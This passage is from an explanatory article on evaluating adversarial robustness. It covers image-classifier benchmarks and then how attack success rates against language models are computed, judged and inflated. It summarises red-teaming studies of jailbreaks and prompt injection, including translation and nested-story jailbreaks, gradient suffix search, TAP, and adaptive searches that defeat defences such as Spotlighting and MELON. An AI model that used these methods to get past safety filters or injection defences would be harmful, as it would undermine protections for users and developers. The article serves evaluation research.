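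Masking remains a problem. Talluri cites work from 2025 on diffusion purification, in which an image generator cleans up the picture before the classifier sees it. The measured robustness of these defences collapsed once testers computed the gradients correctly and allowed for the randomness in the cleaning. Another 2025 paper found masking in TRADES, a widely used training method, under certain settings. Talluri's software screens for masking before it runs any attacks. It caught 11 of 12 known cases (92%), but this is weak evidence because he chose the threshold to reach that rate on those cases.

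### A standard test

AutoAttack, a set of four attacks by Croce and Hein, became the usual remedy. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different measures of the model's error. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and uses only the model's output scores, so masked gradients don't affect it. An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail. AutoAttack also has no settings for the tester to tune, which matters because inventors have often tested their own defences.

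RobustBench uses AutoAttack to track progress in a field of more than 3,000 papers, where it is often unclear which methods work. The organisers generally accept only models that have non-zero gradients, always give the same output for the same input, and do not run an optimisation procedure while classifying. According to Croce and colleagues, defences that break these rules often only make gradient-based attacks harder. Because developers might still tailor defences to AutoAttack, the organisers invite outsiders to submit adaptive attacks, and rank each model by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

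That rule determines which model ranks first. MeanSparse would lead the main CIFAR-10 list with 75.28% if only AutoAttack counted. With the adaptive attack included, a 2024 model by Bartoldson and colleagues leads with 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% ordinary accuracy, and *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) also lists it first. MeanSparse also lost first place on RobustBench's list for CIFAR-100, a harder set with a hundred categories, where it dropped from 44.78% to 42.25%, just below the leader's 42.66%. For ImageNet, which has larger photographs, the best entry in the library's documentation has 59.68% robust accuracy under a limit of 4/255. The lists may not include the best models. *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (2024) reports beating earlier ImageNet records by 11.4 points, but its model is not listed.

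This kind of score is useful for comparing classifiers under one fixed condition that others can reproduce. The 2018 model that established adversarial training, which means training a classifier on attacked images, had 44.04% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test. The current leader's 73.71% is a real improvement under the same limit and the same standard attack. Training methods alone don't explain the 30-point gain, because the newer network is much larger and was trained on 300 million additional synthetic images. Where researchers also hold the network and data constant, even small differences can be meaningful. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) compares fast training methods on one small network and reports 50.45% for its own, 0.46 points above the best earlier fast method, with a standard deviation of 0.20 over four runs.

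A gap of that size would disappear if the two sides ran slightly different tests. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* uses a quarter of the test images and leaves out one of AutoAttack's four parts. Its figures are about 0.5 points higher than the leaderboard's. AutoAttack also isn't the strongest possible attack. Talluri cites a later attack that outperformed it on 16 of 20 defended models.

The choice of software can make a much larger difference. Cinà and colleagues summarise AttackBench, a project that ran 102 attacks on nine networks and allowed each the same number of queries. For every attack, the researchers plotted the model's accuracy against the size of the permitted change, then measured how close this curve came to the best result from all the attacks combined. A score of 100% means the attack matched the best known result at every size. APGD, the self-adjusting form of PGD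 used in AutoAttack, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The causes were often small details, such as the number of restarts or the choice of error measure. Some other attacks crashed. A company that picked the wrong library could therefore unknowingly report high robustness for a weak model, and readers could not detect the problem from the words "tested with APGD" alone. Even the 90.9% is relative to known attacks, since their combined result is only an upper bound on robustness.

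### The cost in ordinary accuracy

Robustness papers usually report ordinary accuracy alongside robust accuracy, but often leave out the accuracy an undefended model would have achieved. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) provides that comparison for 186 models from RobustBench. On the main CIFAR-10 test, defended models are on average 12.0 percentage points less accurate than the best undefended model, which gets 99.5% right. The average gap is 17.9 points on ImageNet and 29.5 on CIFAR-100.

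Part of this gap arises because the most accurate ordinary models often use different architectures from the defended ones. When Bunzel compares models of the same or similar architecture, the average gap falls to 7.6 points on CIFAR-10, 8.5 on ImageNet and 17.5 on CIFAR-100. These figures are a better estimate of the effect of the defence itself, but they are rough because about half of the matches rely on a related architecture, where nobody has published a score for an ordinary model with the exact one. With exact matches only, the CIFAR-100 gap falls to 14.0 points.

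Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone, so he names MeanSparse as the most robust. The actual leader has 93.68% accuracy on unaltered images, so it misclassifies 632 of 10,000, compared with 50 for the best ordinary model. Under Goodfellow's method of weighing accuracy on unaltered images against accuracy on attacked ones, the robust model makes fewer mistakes overall only when attackers alter more than about 7.3% of the images. This assumes that the ordinary model fails on every attacked image, as undefended models do in these tests. Few products are likely to face attack at that rate, though the method treats every mistake as equally serious.

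### Changing the limit, the norm or the kind of change

Each of these scores applies to only one threat model. The simplest way to show this is to keep the norm fixed and vary the limit. In *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels*, Hou and Liu (2026) trained the same small network several times on CIFAR-10, each time against a different ℓ∞ limit, and tested each version at every limit. The table gives accuracy in per cent for three of the versions. Their default attack was 20-step PGD, which is weaker than AutoAttack, so the true figures may be lower.

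| Limit in training | No attack | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.09 | 57.86 | 8.94 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| 1/255 | 93.09 | 86.80 | 76.80 | 51.01 | 20.50 |
| 8/255 | 84.07 | 80.27 | 75.82 | 65.71 | 43.10 |

Of the three versions, the one trained at 8/255 does best against the two larger limits, but it does worse against the smaller ones than the version trained at the limit closest to 8/255. A leaderboard that tests only at 8/255 would rank it first, so the leaderboard would be a poor guide for someone who expects only very small changes.

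Changing the norm can lower the score more. In *Adversarial Robustness against Multiple and Single l_p-Threat Models via Quick Fine-Tuning*, Croce and Hein (2022) took a small CIFAR-10 model trained only against ℓ∞ attacks and tested it under all three norms. They then trained it on a mixture of ℓ∞ and ℓ1 attacks for three more passes through the training data. The table's union column counts an image as robust only if it survives the attacks under every norm.

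| Training | No attack | ℓ∞ (8/255) | ℓ2 (0.5) | ℓ1 (12) | Average of the three | Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ only | 83.7 | 48.1 | 59.8 | 7.7 | 38.5 | 7.7 |
| With extra ℓ∞ and ℓ1 training | 82.7 | 44.3 | 68.1 | 48.7 | 53.7 | 42.2 |

The first model's ℓ∞ score and average are respectable, but its accuracy would fall to 7.7% against an attacker who could choose among the norms. The union score can also be lower than every separate score. After the extra training, the model's lowest score for a single norm is 44.3%, but it classifies only 42.2% of images correctly under all three, because some images that resist the ℓ∞ attacks are misclassified under another norm.

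Accuracy under ℓ2 attacks rose by more than eight points, although the extra training never used them. Croce and Hein explain this with geometry. A guarantee against both ℓ∞ changes of 8/255 and ℓ1 changes of 12 would by itself cover ℓ2 changes only up to about 0.22, well short of the usual 0.5. But a linear classifier that resists two changes also resists every weighted average of them, which by their formula extends the guarantee to about 0.61. They conjecture that neural networks behave in roughly the same way, and the ℓ2 result is consistent with this conjecture.

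Training can raise the union score, but not to the level of the best single-norm scores. Maini and colleagues reached 47.0% on the union, up from 40.6% for previous methods, by training on attacks built by trying a step under each norm at every stage and keeping the most damaging one. Croce and Hein later passed 51% with a much larger network.

Talluri tested ten RobustBench models for the same weakness. Their average score across norms was 12.3 points below their ℓ∞ score, and their score under the worst norm was 23.5 points below it. (The paper's abstract gives 23.5 as the gap between average and worst case, but by its own results that gap is 11.2.) Croce and Hein also found a drop, of about 40 points for their first model. Talluri used smaller ℓ1 limits and an older ℓ1 attack, either of which could make the drop look smaller. Talluri also used the lowest single-norm score, which can overstate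 robustness to the union. The exact figures may be unreliable too, because the paper mislabels several models and, for example, gives 71.07% to one that RobustBench lists at 63.35%.

Some changes do not fit any of these norms, as the attacks on the backgrounds of handwritten digits showed. Croce and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 models on a thousand images with heavy artificial fog. The ordinary model labelled 74.4% correctly, while the three ℓ∞-trained models labelled 38.8%, 31.1% and 22.0% correctly. Fog is an unfavourable case for adversarial training, which they note helps on average across a wider range of corruptions, such as noise and blur. On that broader test, one ℓ∞-trained model scores 82.82% and the ordinary one 73.46%. These are average-case results, because nobody searches for the worst fog or blur for each image. The scores would probably be lower if an attacker could choose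 the corruption.

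## How an attack success rate for a language model is computed

An attack success rate (ASR) for a language model depends on more choices by the tester than a classifier's robust accuracy does. The tester chooses the goals, the number of attempts per goal, the judge and how to combine the judge's verdicts.

### From goals to a percentage

Testers usually write each goal as a plain request, such as "Help me build a phishing website." An attempt is one input and the response to it. The attacker might reword the request, translate it, add a string of odd characters, or send it again unchanged. The judge marks each response 1 if the attack succeeded and 0 if it failed.

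Suppose a tester makes 10 attempts at each of 50 goals, and the judge marks 30 of the 500 responses as successes. The ASR per attempt is 6%. If those 30 successes fall on 12 of the goals, the ASR per goal within 10 attempts is 24%. With n goals, k attempts at each, and J(i, t) as the verdict on attempt t at goal i:

ASR per attempt = (1/nk) × Σᵢ Σₜ J(i, t)

ASR per goal within k attempts = (1/n) × Σᵢ maxₜ J(i, t)

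The two rates are equal when k is 1, and otherwise the second is at least as high. Researchers call both "ASR". Chouldechova and colleagues remark that the name sounds like a share of attacks, although most published figures are shares of goals.

A tester who tries several jailbreaks must also choose how to combine the results. Say that jailbreak A works on 15 of the 50 goals and jailbreak B works on 15 others. The rate is 60% if a goal counts as achieved when any jailbreak works, and 30% if the tester reports only the best single jailbreak. The higher figure describes an attacker who tries every jailbreak, and the lower one describes someone who copies the most effective jailbreak from a forum. Chouldechova and colleagues found both measures labelled "Top-1". Papers also differ in whether the researchers developed the attack on the same goals they later scored it on, which can inflate the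 rate.

### The effect of the attempt budget

Suppose each attempt at a goal succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, meaning that the outcome of one does not change the chances of the next. Each attempt fails with probability 1 − p, so k attempts in a row all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. It follows that

P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, give the example of an attack that has the same probability of success, p = 1%, on every attempt. The probability of at least one success reaches about 60% after 90 attempts.

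The formula applies to a single goal. A test averages over many goals, each with its own p, so the average single-attempt rate does not determine the success rate over repeated attempts. The table compares two hypothetical systems with the same average single-attempt rate.

| Attempts per goal | System A: every goal succeeds 2% of the time | System B: 2% of goals always succeed, the rest never do |
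|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 2% |
| 10 | 18% | 2% |
| 100 | 87% | 2% |

An attacker who keeps trying can get almost anything out of system A. Against system B, an attacker can achieve a few goals on the first attempt, but repeated attempts don't achieve any others. B is also easier to fix, because all its failures involve those few goals.

For a given average success rate per attempt, the success rate after k attempts is highest when all goals are equally hard, as in system A. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p rises, so raising p adds little for a goal that is already easy. Putting the average into the formula therefore gives an upper limit on the rate after k attempts, provided that the attempts at each goal are independent.

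### Two hundred attempts on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 includes a test of indirect prompt injection against the model while it operated a computer through a graphical interface. An automated attacker built by the security firm Gray Swan wrote the injections. With extended thinking on and Anthropic's extra safeguards off, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the attacker achieved 78.6% of the goals within 200 attempts. With the safeguards on, the figures were 9.7% and 57.1%.

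The attacker failed to achieve about a fifth of the goals within 200 attempts. If every attempt had had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the attacker would have achieved 98% of goals within 20 attempts, and the chance of failing at a given goal 200 times would have been about one in 10^17. The main reason for the gap must be that some goals were harder than others, as in system B. The attempts were also not independent, because the attacker could refine its injections as it went. But refinement should raise the 200-attempt success rate above the formula's prediction, so the differences in difficulty must have been large enough to outweigh it.

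The test probably had very few goals. Every 200-attempt rate in Anthropic's results for it is a multiple of one-fourteenth (57.1% is 8/14 and 78.6% is 11/14), which suggests that there were 14 goals and that attacks on Opus 4.6 failed on three. If so, a 95% confidence interval for its 78.6% rate runs from roughly 52% to 92%. The older Claude Opus 4.5 also scored 78.6% after 200 attempts in the same conditions, but 28.0% after one. Opus 4.6 therefore looks much more resistant than Opus 4.5 to a single attempt, but no more resistant to 200. Anthropic expects lower rates in real use because the test scenarios were simplified and the model could always find the injection.

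Anthropic's browser test had many more scenarios (389), with ten attempts at each. Anthropic reported both kinds of rate, so we can compare the formula's prediction with the result. The figures below are for extended thinking without safeguards.

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success, as the formula predicts | Scenarios with a success, as observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.29% | 2.9% | 2.06% |
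| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.40% | 48.4% | 18.77% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20.45% | 89.9% | 54.24% |

The formula overestimates in every row. Another possible reason for part of the gap is that Anthropic counted only injections the model viewed, and some scenarios may have had fewer than ten of those.

Later models have lower attack success rates. *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, an article on the technology news site The Decoder, gives rates of 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5 within 15 attempts on a general Gray Swan test. These figures don't show how often attacks would succeed within 200 attempts.

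### Estimating the rate for a larger budget

A tester who has recorded more attempts than the budget of interest can estimate the success rate for that budget without assuming a value for p. If c of n recorded attempts at a goal succeeded, the chance that a random selection of k of them contains at least one success is 1 − C(n − c, k)/C(n, k), where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, the estimate for 5 attempts is 1 − 56/252, or 78%. The formula works only when k is no larger than n. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, trace this estimator to research on code generation.

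The obvious way to estimate success for a larger budget of k attempts, putting each goal's observed success share p into 1 − (1 − p)^k, is inaccurate for hard goals. If attempts at a goal succeed 0.3% of the time, a tester will often see no success in 100 attempts and will predict that none will ever come. But an attacker with 1,000 attempts would achieve that goal about 95% of the time.

Feng and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution, a flexible curve with two parameters, α and β, to the success probabilities of all the goals. For large k, the share of goals that the attacker has not achieved after k attempts is roughly a constant times k^(−α). With α = 0.4, for example, making ten times as many attempts multiplies that share by about 0.4, so 50% of goals unachieved after 100 attempts would become 20% after 1,000. They tested the method on 159 harmful requests and twelve combinations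 of attack, model and judge, using 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate after 1,000. The average error was 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the obvious method.

The fit holds only for one combination of attack, model, judge and set of goals. It also assumes that attempts at the same goal are independent, so it is poor at predicting the success of attackers who learn from failure. Within those limits, it explains why the ranking of two attacks can change as the number of attempts grows. Against GPT-4.1-mini, an attack that randomly altered letters in the request did worse on the first attempt than one that added machine-written suffixes. It had overtaken the suffix attack by the fifteenth attempt, and after 1,000 attempts its success rate was 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the suffix attack.

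Individual attacks also vary in reliability. Freenor, Alvarez and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming*, had GPT-4o write 384 attacks and ran each one 50 times against another copy of GPT-4o. Many attacks almost never worked, while a smaller group worked much more often. A test that tries each attack only once can't distinguish an attack that succeeded by luck from one that nearly always works, which is far more useful to an attacker because it can be reused.

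### Comparisons with unequal budgets

An attack can have a higher ASR because it was given more attempts, and readers may mistake this for a better attack. Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a 2023 paper in which Huang and colleagues compared their own method with Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), which uses the model's gradients to find a suffix that makes the model more likely to comply. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an open model from Meta, the new method scored 0.89 and GCG scored 0.31. But GCG got one response for each request, while the new method sampled 392 (8 under each of 49 settings of the model) and used a scoring program to choose the most promising one for the judge. A request that succeeds 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer test would have given GCG 392 attempts too, using the suffixes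 it produced during its search.

They also checked whether the settings themselves made the model more vulnerable, as Huang and colleagues had argued. The main setting was temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is. For 100 requests, the success rate of a single response stayed at about 0.2 except at the highest temperatures, while the rate for the best of 49 responses climbed steadily. Raising the temperature made many requests less likely to succeed but moved others from almost no chance to a small one. This barely changed the average but made the model more like system A, so repeated sampling increased the success rate more.

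An elaborate jailbreak is useful only if it works better than repeating the unaltered request. Chouldechova and colleagues took 160 requests from a large comparison of 17 jailbreak methods by Chu and colleagues and sent each one, unaltered, 50 times to Llama 2 7B Chat at a high temperature. At least one response succeeded for 83% of the requests. In the original comparison, the best jailbreak scored 88% on this model with about the same number of attempts, and most scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so their scores are not exactly comparable, but it seems doubtful that the lower-scoring methods work better than repetition.

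Nguyen and colleagues found something similar at a more ordinary temperature. When they sent each of 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 7B once, none succeeded. When they sent each one 100 times with the same wording, a model acting as judge found at least one success for half of them. They also changed the number of responses allowed for two jailbreaks against another model, Vicuna. One jailbreak, which wraps the request in a nested story, scored 32% with a single response, while another, which repeatedly rewrites the request, scored 64% with up to 25. When both had at most five responses, the nested-story jailbreak scored 66% and the rewriting jailbreak 16%. The rewriting jailbreak also ran only one search in this second test, down from five separate searches, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

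Repetition also gives the judge more chances to make a mistake. If a judge wrongly marks 1% of harmless responses as successes, and its mistakes are independent, it has a 63% chance of marking at least one of 100 harmless responses as a success. High temperatures also produce garbled text, which some judges misclassify. Nguyen and colleagues informally checked their 100-response results by hand and estimated that the attack had truly succeeded on about 42% of requests, not far below the judge's 50%. The 0.83 result could contain more error of this kind because the temperature was much higher.

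### Mistakes by the judge

For a test with one attempt per goal, Chouldechova and colleagues give a formula for the effect of these mistakes. Let α now be the true attack success probability. The judge's true positive rate (TPR) is the share of real successes that it recognises, and its false positive rate (FPR) is the share of failures that it wrongly marks as successes. Then

expected ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

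A judge can make one of two equally vulnerable systems look considerably less secure, even if it is equally accurate on both. Suppose attacks succeed half the time on each system, so α = 0.5, and the judge gives the right verdict on 80% of the responses from each. On the first system, the judge recognises 76% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 16% of failed ones as successes, so the expected ASR is 0.76 × 0.5 + 0.16 × 0.5 = 0.46. On the second, it recognises 90% of successful attacks and wrongly counts 30% of failed ones, so the expected ASR is 0.90 × 0.5 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.60.

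A tester who knows the two error rates can reverse the calculation:

α = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

This returns 0.5 for both systems. But the tester needs a sample of human-labelled responses from each system to estimate the judge's error rates. Chouldechova and colleagues report that jailbreak studies rarely measure a judge's performance for each system separately. False positives matter most when real successes are rare. If the true rate is 1% and the judge recognises 90% of successes but wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes, the expected ASR is 2.9%, nearly three times the true rate.

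Published results suggest that such errors vary between models. Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often misclassified Claude 2.1's distinctive safe responses as compliance, but rarely made this error with other models. In the same study, a rule-based judge gave an ASR of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge gave 64% and 36%, reversing the order.

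### What counts as harm

Judges can also disagree because they apply different definitions of success. Nguyen and colleagues ran eight jailbreaks against three small open models and scored the responses with three judges. The first, keyword matching, counted any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second was a classifier that Huang and colleagues had built from human preferences between pairs of answers. The third was the model Qwen3-30B, instructed to assess whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was.

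Translating the requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded in 144 of 150 cases (96.0%) by keyword matching, 94 (62.7%) by the classifier and 4 (2.7%) by Qwen3. It was the best of the eight jailbreaks on the first two measures and the worst on the third. On Vicuna, 31 of the 50 responses chosen for scoring only translated the request back into English, which involved no refusal but gave the attacker nothing. The order of the two model-based judges was reversed for the nested story, where Qwen3 found a success rate of 37.3% and the classifier found no successes. Nguyen and colleagues ran the full experiment only once and did not validate Qwen3 as a judge, so the individual rates are rough, but random variation could hardly explain the 93-point gap between keyword matching and Qwen3 for translation.

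*What Counts as Attack Success?* (Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 76 papers on red teaming. Only five developed their own definition of harm, and 23 gave none. Most of the others relied on earlier work, an existing model or a rating scale.

Wan and colleagues then applied eight judges to identical responses from two Meta models, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. One of the researchers also hand-labelled 1,040 responses to a GCG attack. By the human labels, the attack succeeded 4.2% of the time on Llama-2 and 5.0% on Llama-3, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The judges' rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. A classifier from the HarmBench project gave 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool gave 3.5% and 7.7%, so each made a different model look weaker. The HarmBench classifier missed many of Llama-3's responses to requests for misinformation.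 OpenAI's tool, which is given only the response, flagged refusals that mentioned bombs or weapons.

All eight judges gave the same verdict on 928 of the 1,040 responses, but 918 of those were failures. The 112 disputed responses included 39 of the 48 that the human had labelled as successes, so the judges disagreed about most of the responses that the attack success rate is meant to count. One judge counted exactly 48 successes but missed 16 of the real ones and wrongly added 16 others, so even a correct total doesn't show that a judge labelled the responses correctly.

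Part of the disagreement is over whether success means following the instruction or producing something that could do harm. In one case, the model agreed to a request for bomb-making instructions but gave a recipe for a sauce. In another, it wrote a fake news story as asked, but the story was about pirates demanding a victim's underwear. Wan and colleagues counted steps towards a weapon as a success even if the steps would not fully work, but counted fake news only if someone might plausibly believe it and come to harm. Other researchers could reasonably use different criteria. The human labels came from one person, so they are a stated reference point rather than the truth about harm.

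The attack success rate also depends on the cutoff for counting an attack as successful. When a judge scored harm from 1 to 5, the rate was 4.6% if scores of 3 and above counted and 1.3% if only 5 counted.

### Verdicts that change from one run to the next

A model acting as judge can give different verdicts on the same response. Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) studied this with four jailbreak methods, five open models and two judges from Meta's Llama Guard series. They ran the judge on each response up to ten times and counted an attack as successful only if every verdict was "harmful". Requiring ten harmful verdicts instead of one lowered the attack success rate by 12 to 24 percentage points. For PAIR, an attack in which one model keeps revising the jailbreak, the rate fell from 96% to 80%.

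The judge's temperature had a larger effect. At a temperature of 0, the judge gave each response the same verdict every time, so one verdict and ten produced the same rate. Raising the temperature to 1 lowered the ten-verdict rate by 15 to 54 percentage points. The largest drop, from 86% to 32%, was for an attack spread over several turns of conversation. The ranking of the attacks stayed the same when the number of verdicts changed, so this source of error affected comparisons within the study less than it affected the absolute rates.

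Monteuuis and colleagues regard the one-verdict rate as inflated, which seems only partly right. If a judge calls a response harmful nine times out of ten, it will do so ten times in a row only 35% of the time (0.9^10), although most people would count the response as harmful. The ten-verdict rule therefore sets a stricter standard, and repeated verdicts test the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy. The sizes of the effects are also uncertain. The paper gives the number of prompts as ten in one passage and 1,000 in another, and rates such as 96% and 32% are consistent with ten prompts run five times each. With ten prompts, a different result on one prompt changes a single run's rate by ten percentage points.

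A commercial model can give different answers to the same question even with the temperature set to zero. In a side test with harmless questions, Monteuuis and colleagues found that answers at temperature zero matched exactly 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

### Requests that break no rule

An attack success rate is misleading if the test's requests are harmless, even with a perfect judge. Chouldechova and colleagues became suspicious of the 160 requests from Chu and colleagues because models complied with so many of them without any jailbreak. The reported rates for a single, unaltered request ranged from 0.31 to 0.52 depending on the model, and reached 0.8 to 0.94 in some categories. One "adult content" request was "How do adult content creators manage their online presence?", and answering it would not violate the companies' policies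 under any reasonable reading.

They then compared the ten requests under "political activities" with the OpenAI policy probably in force at the time. Complying with one request would clearly have broken the policy, seven were borderline, and two were clearly allowed. Many only asked whether the model *could* write campaign material. The requests therefore don't support the conclusion of Chu and colleagues, who inferred from an ASR above 0.80 that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were especially vulnerable in this category despite OpenAI's explicit ban. Comparisons between categories are also a problem because nobody has checked that the requests are equally hard, so a model may do worse in one category because its requests are harder.

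The 0.83 for repeated sampling came from the same 160 requests. It can be compared fairly with results for jailbreaks tested on that set, but it does not measure the share of truly harmful requests that Llama 2 will eventually comply with.

### What to report alongside the rate

Published attack success rates for the same model can differ widely depending on which attacks are counted and how they are graded. The Decoder reported that Gray Swan's prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 63% of the time within 100 attempts. In its document on Opus 4.6, Anthropic reports a 100-attempt rate of 16.5% for Opus 4.5 on a Gray Swan benchmark. Anthropic explains that it now counts only indirect injections, excluding attacks by malicious users, and that it and Gray Swan have corrected grading errors. Without this explanation, a reader might think the model had become far more secure.

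An attack success rate can be compared with others only if its report identifies the goals and explains how the tester chose them. The report also needs to give the target's version and settings, including which safeguards were on, and the access and computing power the attack required. It should state the attempt budget, any rule for stopping early, and whether the percentage counts attempts or goals. It should also give the judge's definition of success, version, instructions, temperature and cutoff, along with its error rates for each system and each kind of attack. Nguyen and colleagues also recommend sending the unaltered requests with the same budget, and reporting the rate at several budgets, because attacks that use the same number of responses can require very different amounts of computing.

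Most of this fits in a short paragraph. An imaginary example, for a test of one named version of a chatbot with its usual filters on, might read:

"For 12 of 60 fraud-related goals (20%, 95% confidence interval 12% to 32%), at least one of 50 attempts produced instructions that would help someone commit the fraud. The rate was 3% after one attempt and 10% after ten. Sending each request unaltered 50 times achieved 4 of the 60 goals. A model flagged possible successes, and two people checked every flagged response. They also checked 400 unflagged responses and found one success the model had missed."

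When successes are rare, testers can check every flagged response by hand, which removes most of the false positives that build up over many attempts. They should also keep each response and its verdict. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for their case studies because the existing records were not detailed enough to recalculate the rates. With a full log, another researcher can recalculate the rate using a different judge or fewer attempts without attacking the system again.

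## How the strength of the attacker changes the score

A full log lets other researchers regrade a model's responses, but it contains only the attacks that the testers tried. A stronger attacker might have broken the same system many times more often. Testers can use a fixed list of attacks, a program that searches for new ones, or human attackers, and the choice can change the attack success rate from near zero to nearly 100%.

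### Fixed lists, search programs and people

A static test uses a fixed list of attacks prepared beforehand. It costs little, and anyone with the list can repeat it exactly, so it suits developers checking that a new version of a model is no weaker than the last. But it misses every attack that isn't on the list. Lists also go out of date, because developers train their models on published attacks and similar ones.

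An adaptive attack changes in response to the defence it faces. Often one language model writes an attack, reads the target's reply and a score for how close the attack came to succeeding, and tries again. The number of queries needed depends on the method. GCG, a gradient-based search for suffixes, normally sends 512 queries at each of 500 steps, or 256,000 queries for one short suffix, while some newer searches succeed within a few dozen. Other researchers can rerun a search program, but they won't get identical results because chance and the choice of attacking model both affect the outcome. A search program also optimises only for what its scoring rule rewards. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacking model that earned high scores by repeating a phrase until the target echoed it, which revealed nothing useful about the defence.

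Human attackers can try ideas that nobody has programmed. But they are expensive, their skill varies, and nobody can repeat a contest exactly, because the participants have learned from the first one. They also choose which systems to attack, so a system may survive because few people were interested enough to try.

### Twelve defences that looked strong

Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, re-tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They chose the attack methods they thought most likely to work against each defence and checked the successes by hand. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences on at least one model, though some rates were much lower when the target was GPT-5 Mini.

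Much of the work used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does simulated office tasks and an attacker plants text in the material it reads. The static attack was a single template that comes with the benchmark. The adaptive attack was a search program that could make up to 800 queries per scenario. The table gives the success rates of both attacks against two models, without a defence and with six of the defences. Spotlighting marks off the trusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. PIGuard, PromptGuard and Model Armor are separate filters that look for attacks. MELON runs the task a second time without the user's request and raises an alarm if the agent takes the same actions.

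| Defence | Gemini 2.5 Pro, static | Gemini 2.5 Pro, search | GPT-5 Mini, static | GPT-5 Mini, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 0% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 0% | 47% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 21% | 95% | 0% | 69% |
| PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 0% | 75% |
| Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 0% | 56% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 0% | 49% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 0% | 71% |

The template never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without a defence, so it could not show whether any defence helped. The search did reveal differences between the defences. Nasr and colleagues conclude that prompt-based defences add no robustness. This fits the Gemini results but seems too strong for GPT-5 Mini, where Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. Chance would not normally produce a gap that large with 80 scenarios, but the researchers warn that the search varies a good deal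 between runs, and they ran it only once per scenario. PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but it also cut the share of ordinary tasks the agent completed from 74% to 39%.

Some of the difference between static and search results may come from the number of attempts, since the search had up to 800 and the researchers give no result for repeating the template as often. Information about the defence also raised the success rate, though less than one might expect. Against MELON on another model, Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about the defence and 95% with full details of how it worked.

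The 12 defences are not a fair sample of those a developer could use. The researchers left out designs in which the agent commits to a plan before reading any untrusted material, because their attacks were bound to fail against them in most of the scenarios. These designs suit fewer tasks, since an agent often has to read something before it knows what to do next.

### The same gap on newer models

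Static attacks succeed even less often on more recent models. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* (Franco, 2026) tested three Anthropic models on 7,826 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models agreed. Six static disguises, such as ciphers and role-play templates, succeeded in 80 of 46,956 attempts (0.17%) on Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 of 46,956 (0.04%) on Claude Fable 5. An adaptive method called Tree of Attacks with Pruning (TAP), which develops several lines of attack and drops the weakest, succeeded on 8.5% of requests with Opus 4.8, 5.0% with Fable 5 and 8.8% with the newer Fable 5.1.

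These rates have different denominators because the static rate counts each disguise as a separate attempt, while the TAP rate counts a whole search as one. If the 80 static successes all fell on different requests, the static attacks would have succeeded on 1.0% of the requests against Opus 4.8. That is six times the published static rate but about an eighth of TAP's.

In a third method, which does not fully belong to either group, an attacking model rewrote each request once, using human persuasion techniques, without seeing the target's reply. This succeeded on 3.0% of requests with Opus 4.8, 0.4% with Fable 5 and 7.6% with Fable 5.1. Some of the increase from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 may be due to the attacker, because Franco used a newer attacking model for Fable 5.1 and did not rerun the tests on Fable 5 with it. Franco points out that a stronger attacker should not make a target safer,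 yet TAP's success rate on child-safety requests fell from 10.2% to 5.5%. The attacker is therefore unlikely to explain the whole increase, but how much easier Fable 5.1 is to persuade remains uncertain.

Fable 5 also returned no text for 44% of the attempts in the TAP and persuasion tests, compared with 9% for Opus 4.8. Among attempts that got a response, TAP succeeded about equally often against the two models (9.7% and 10.1%). Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage under TAP comes mostly from its higher refusal rate. The original rates seem more relevant for judging security, because an attacker who gets no answer gains nothing.

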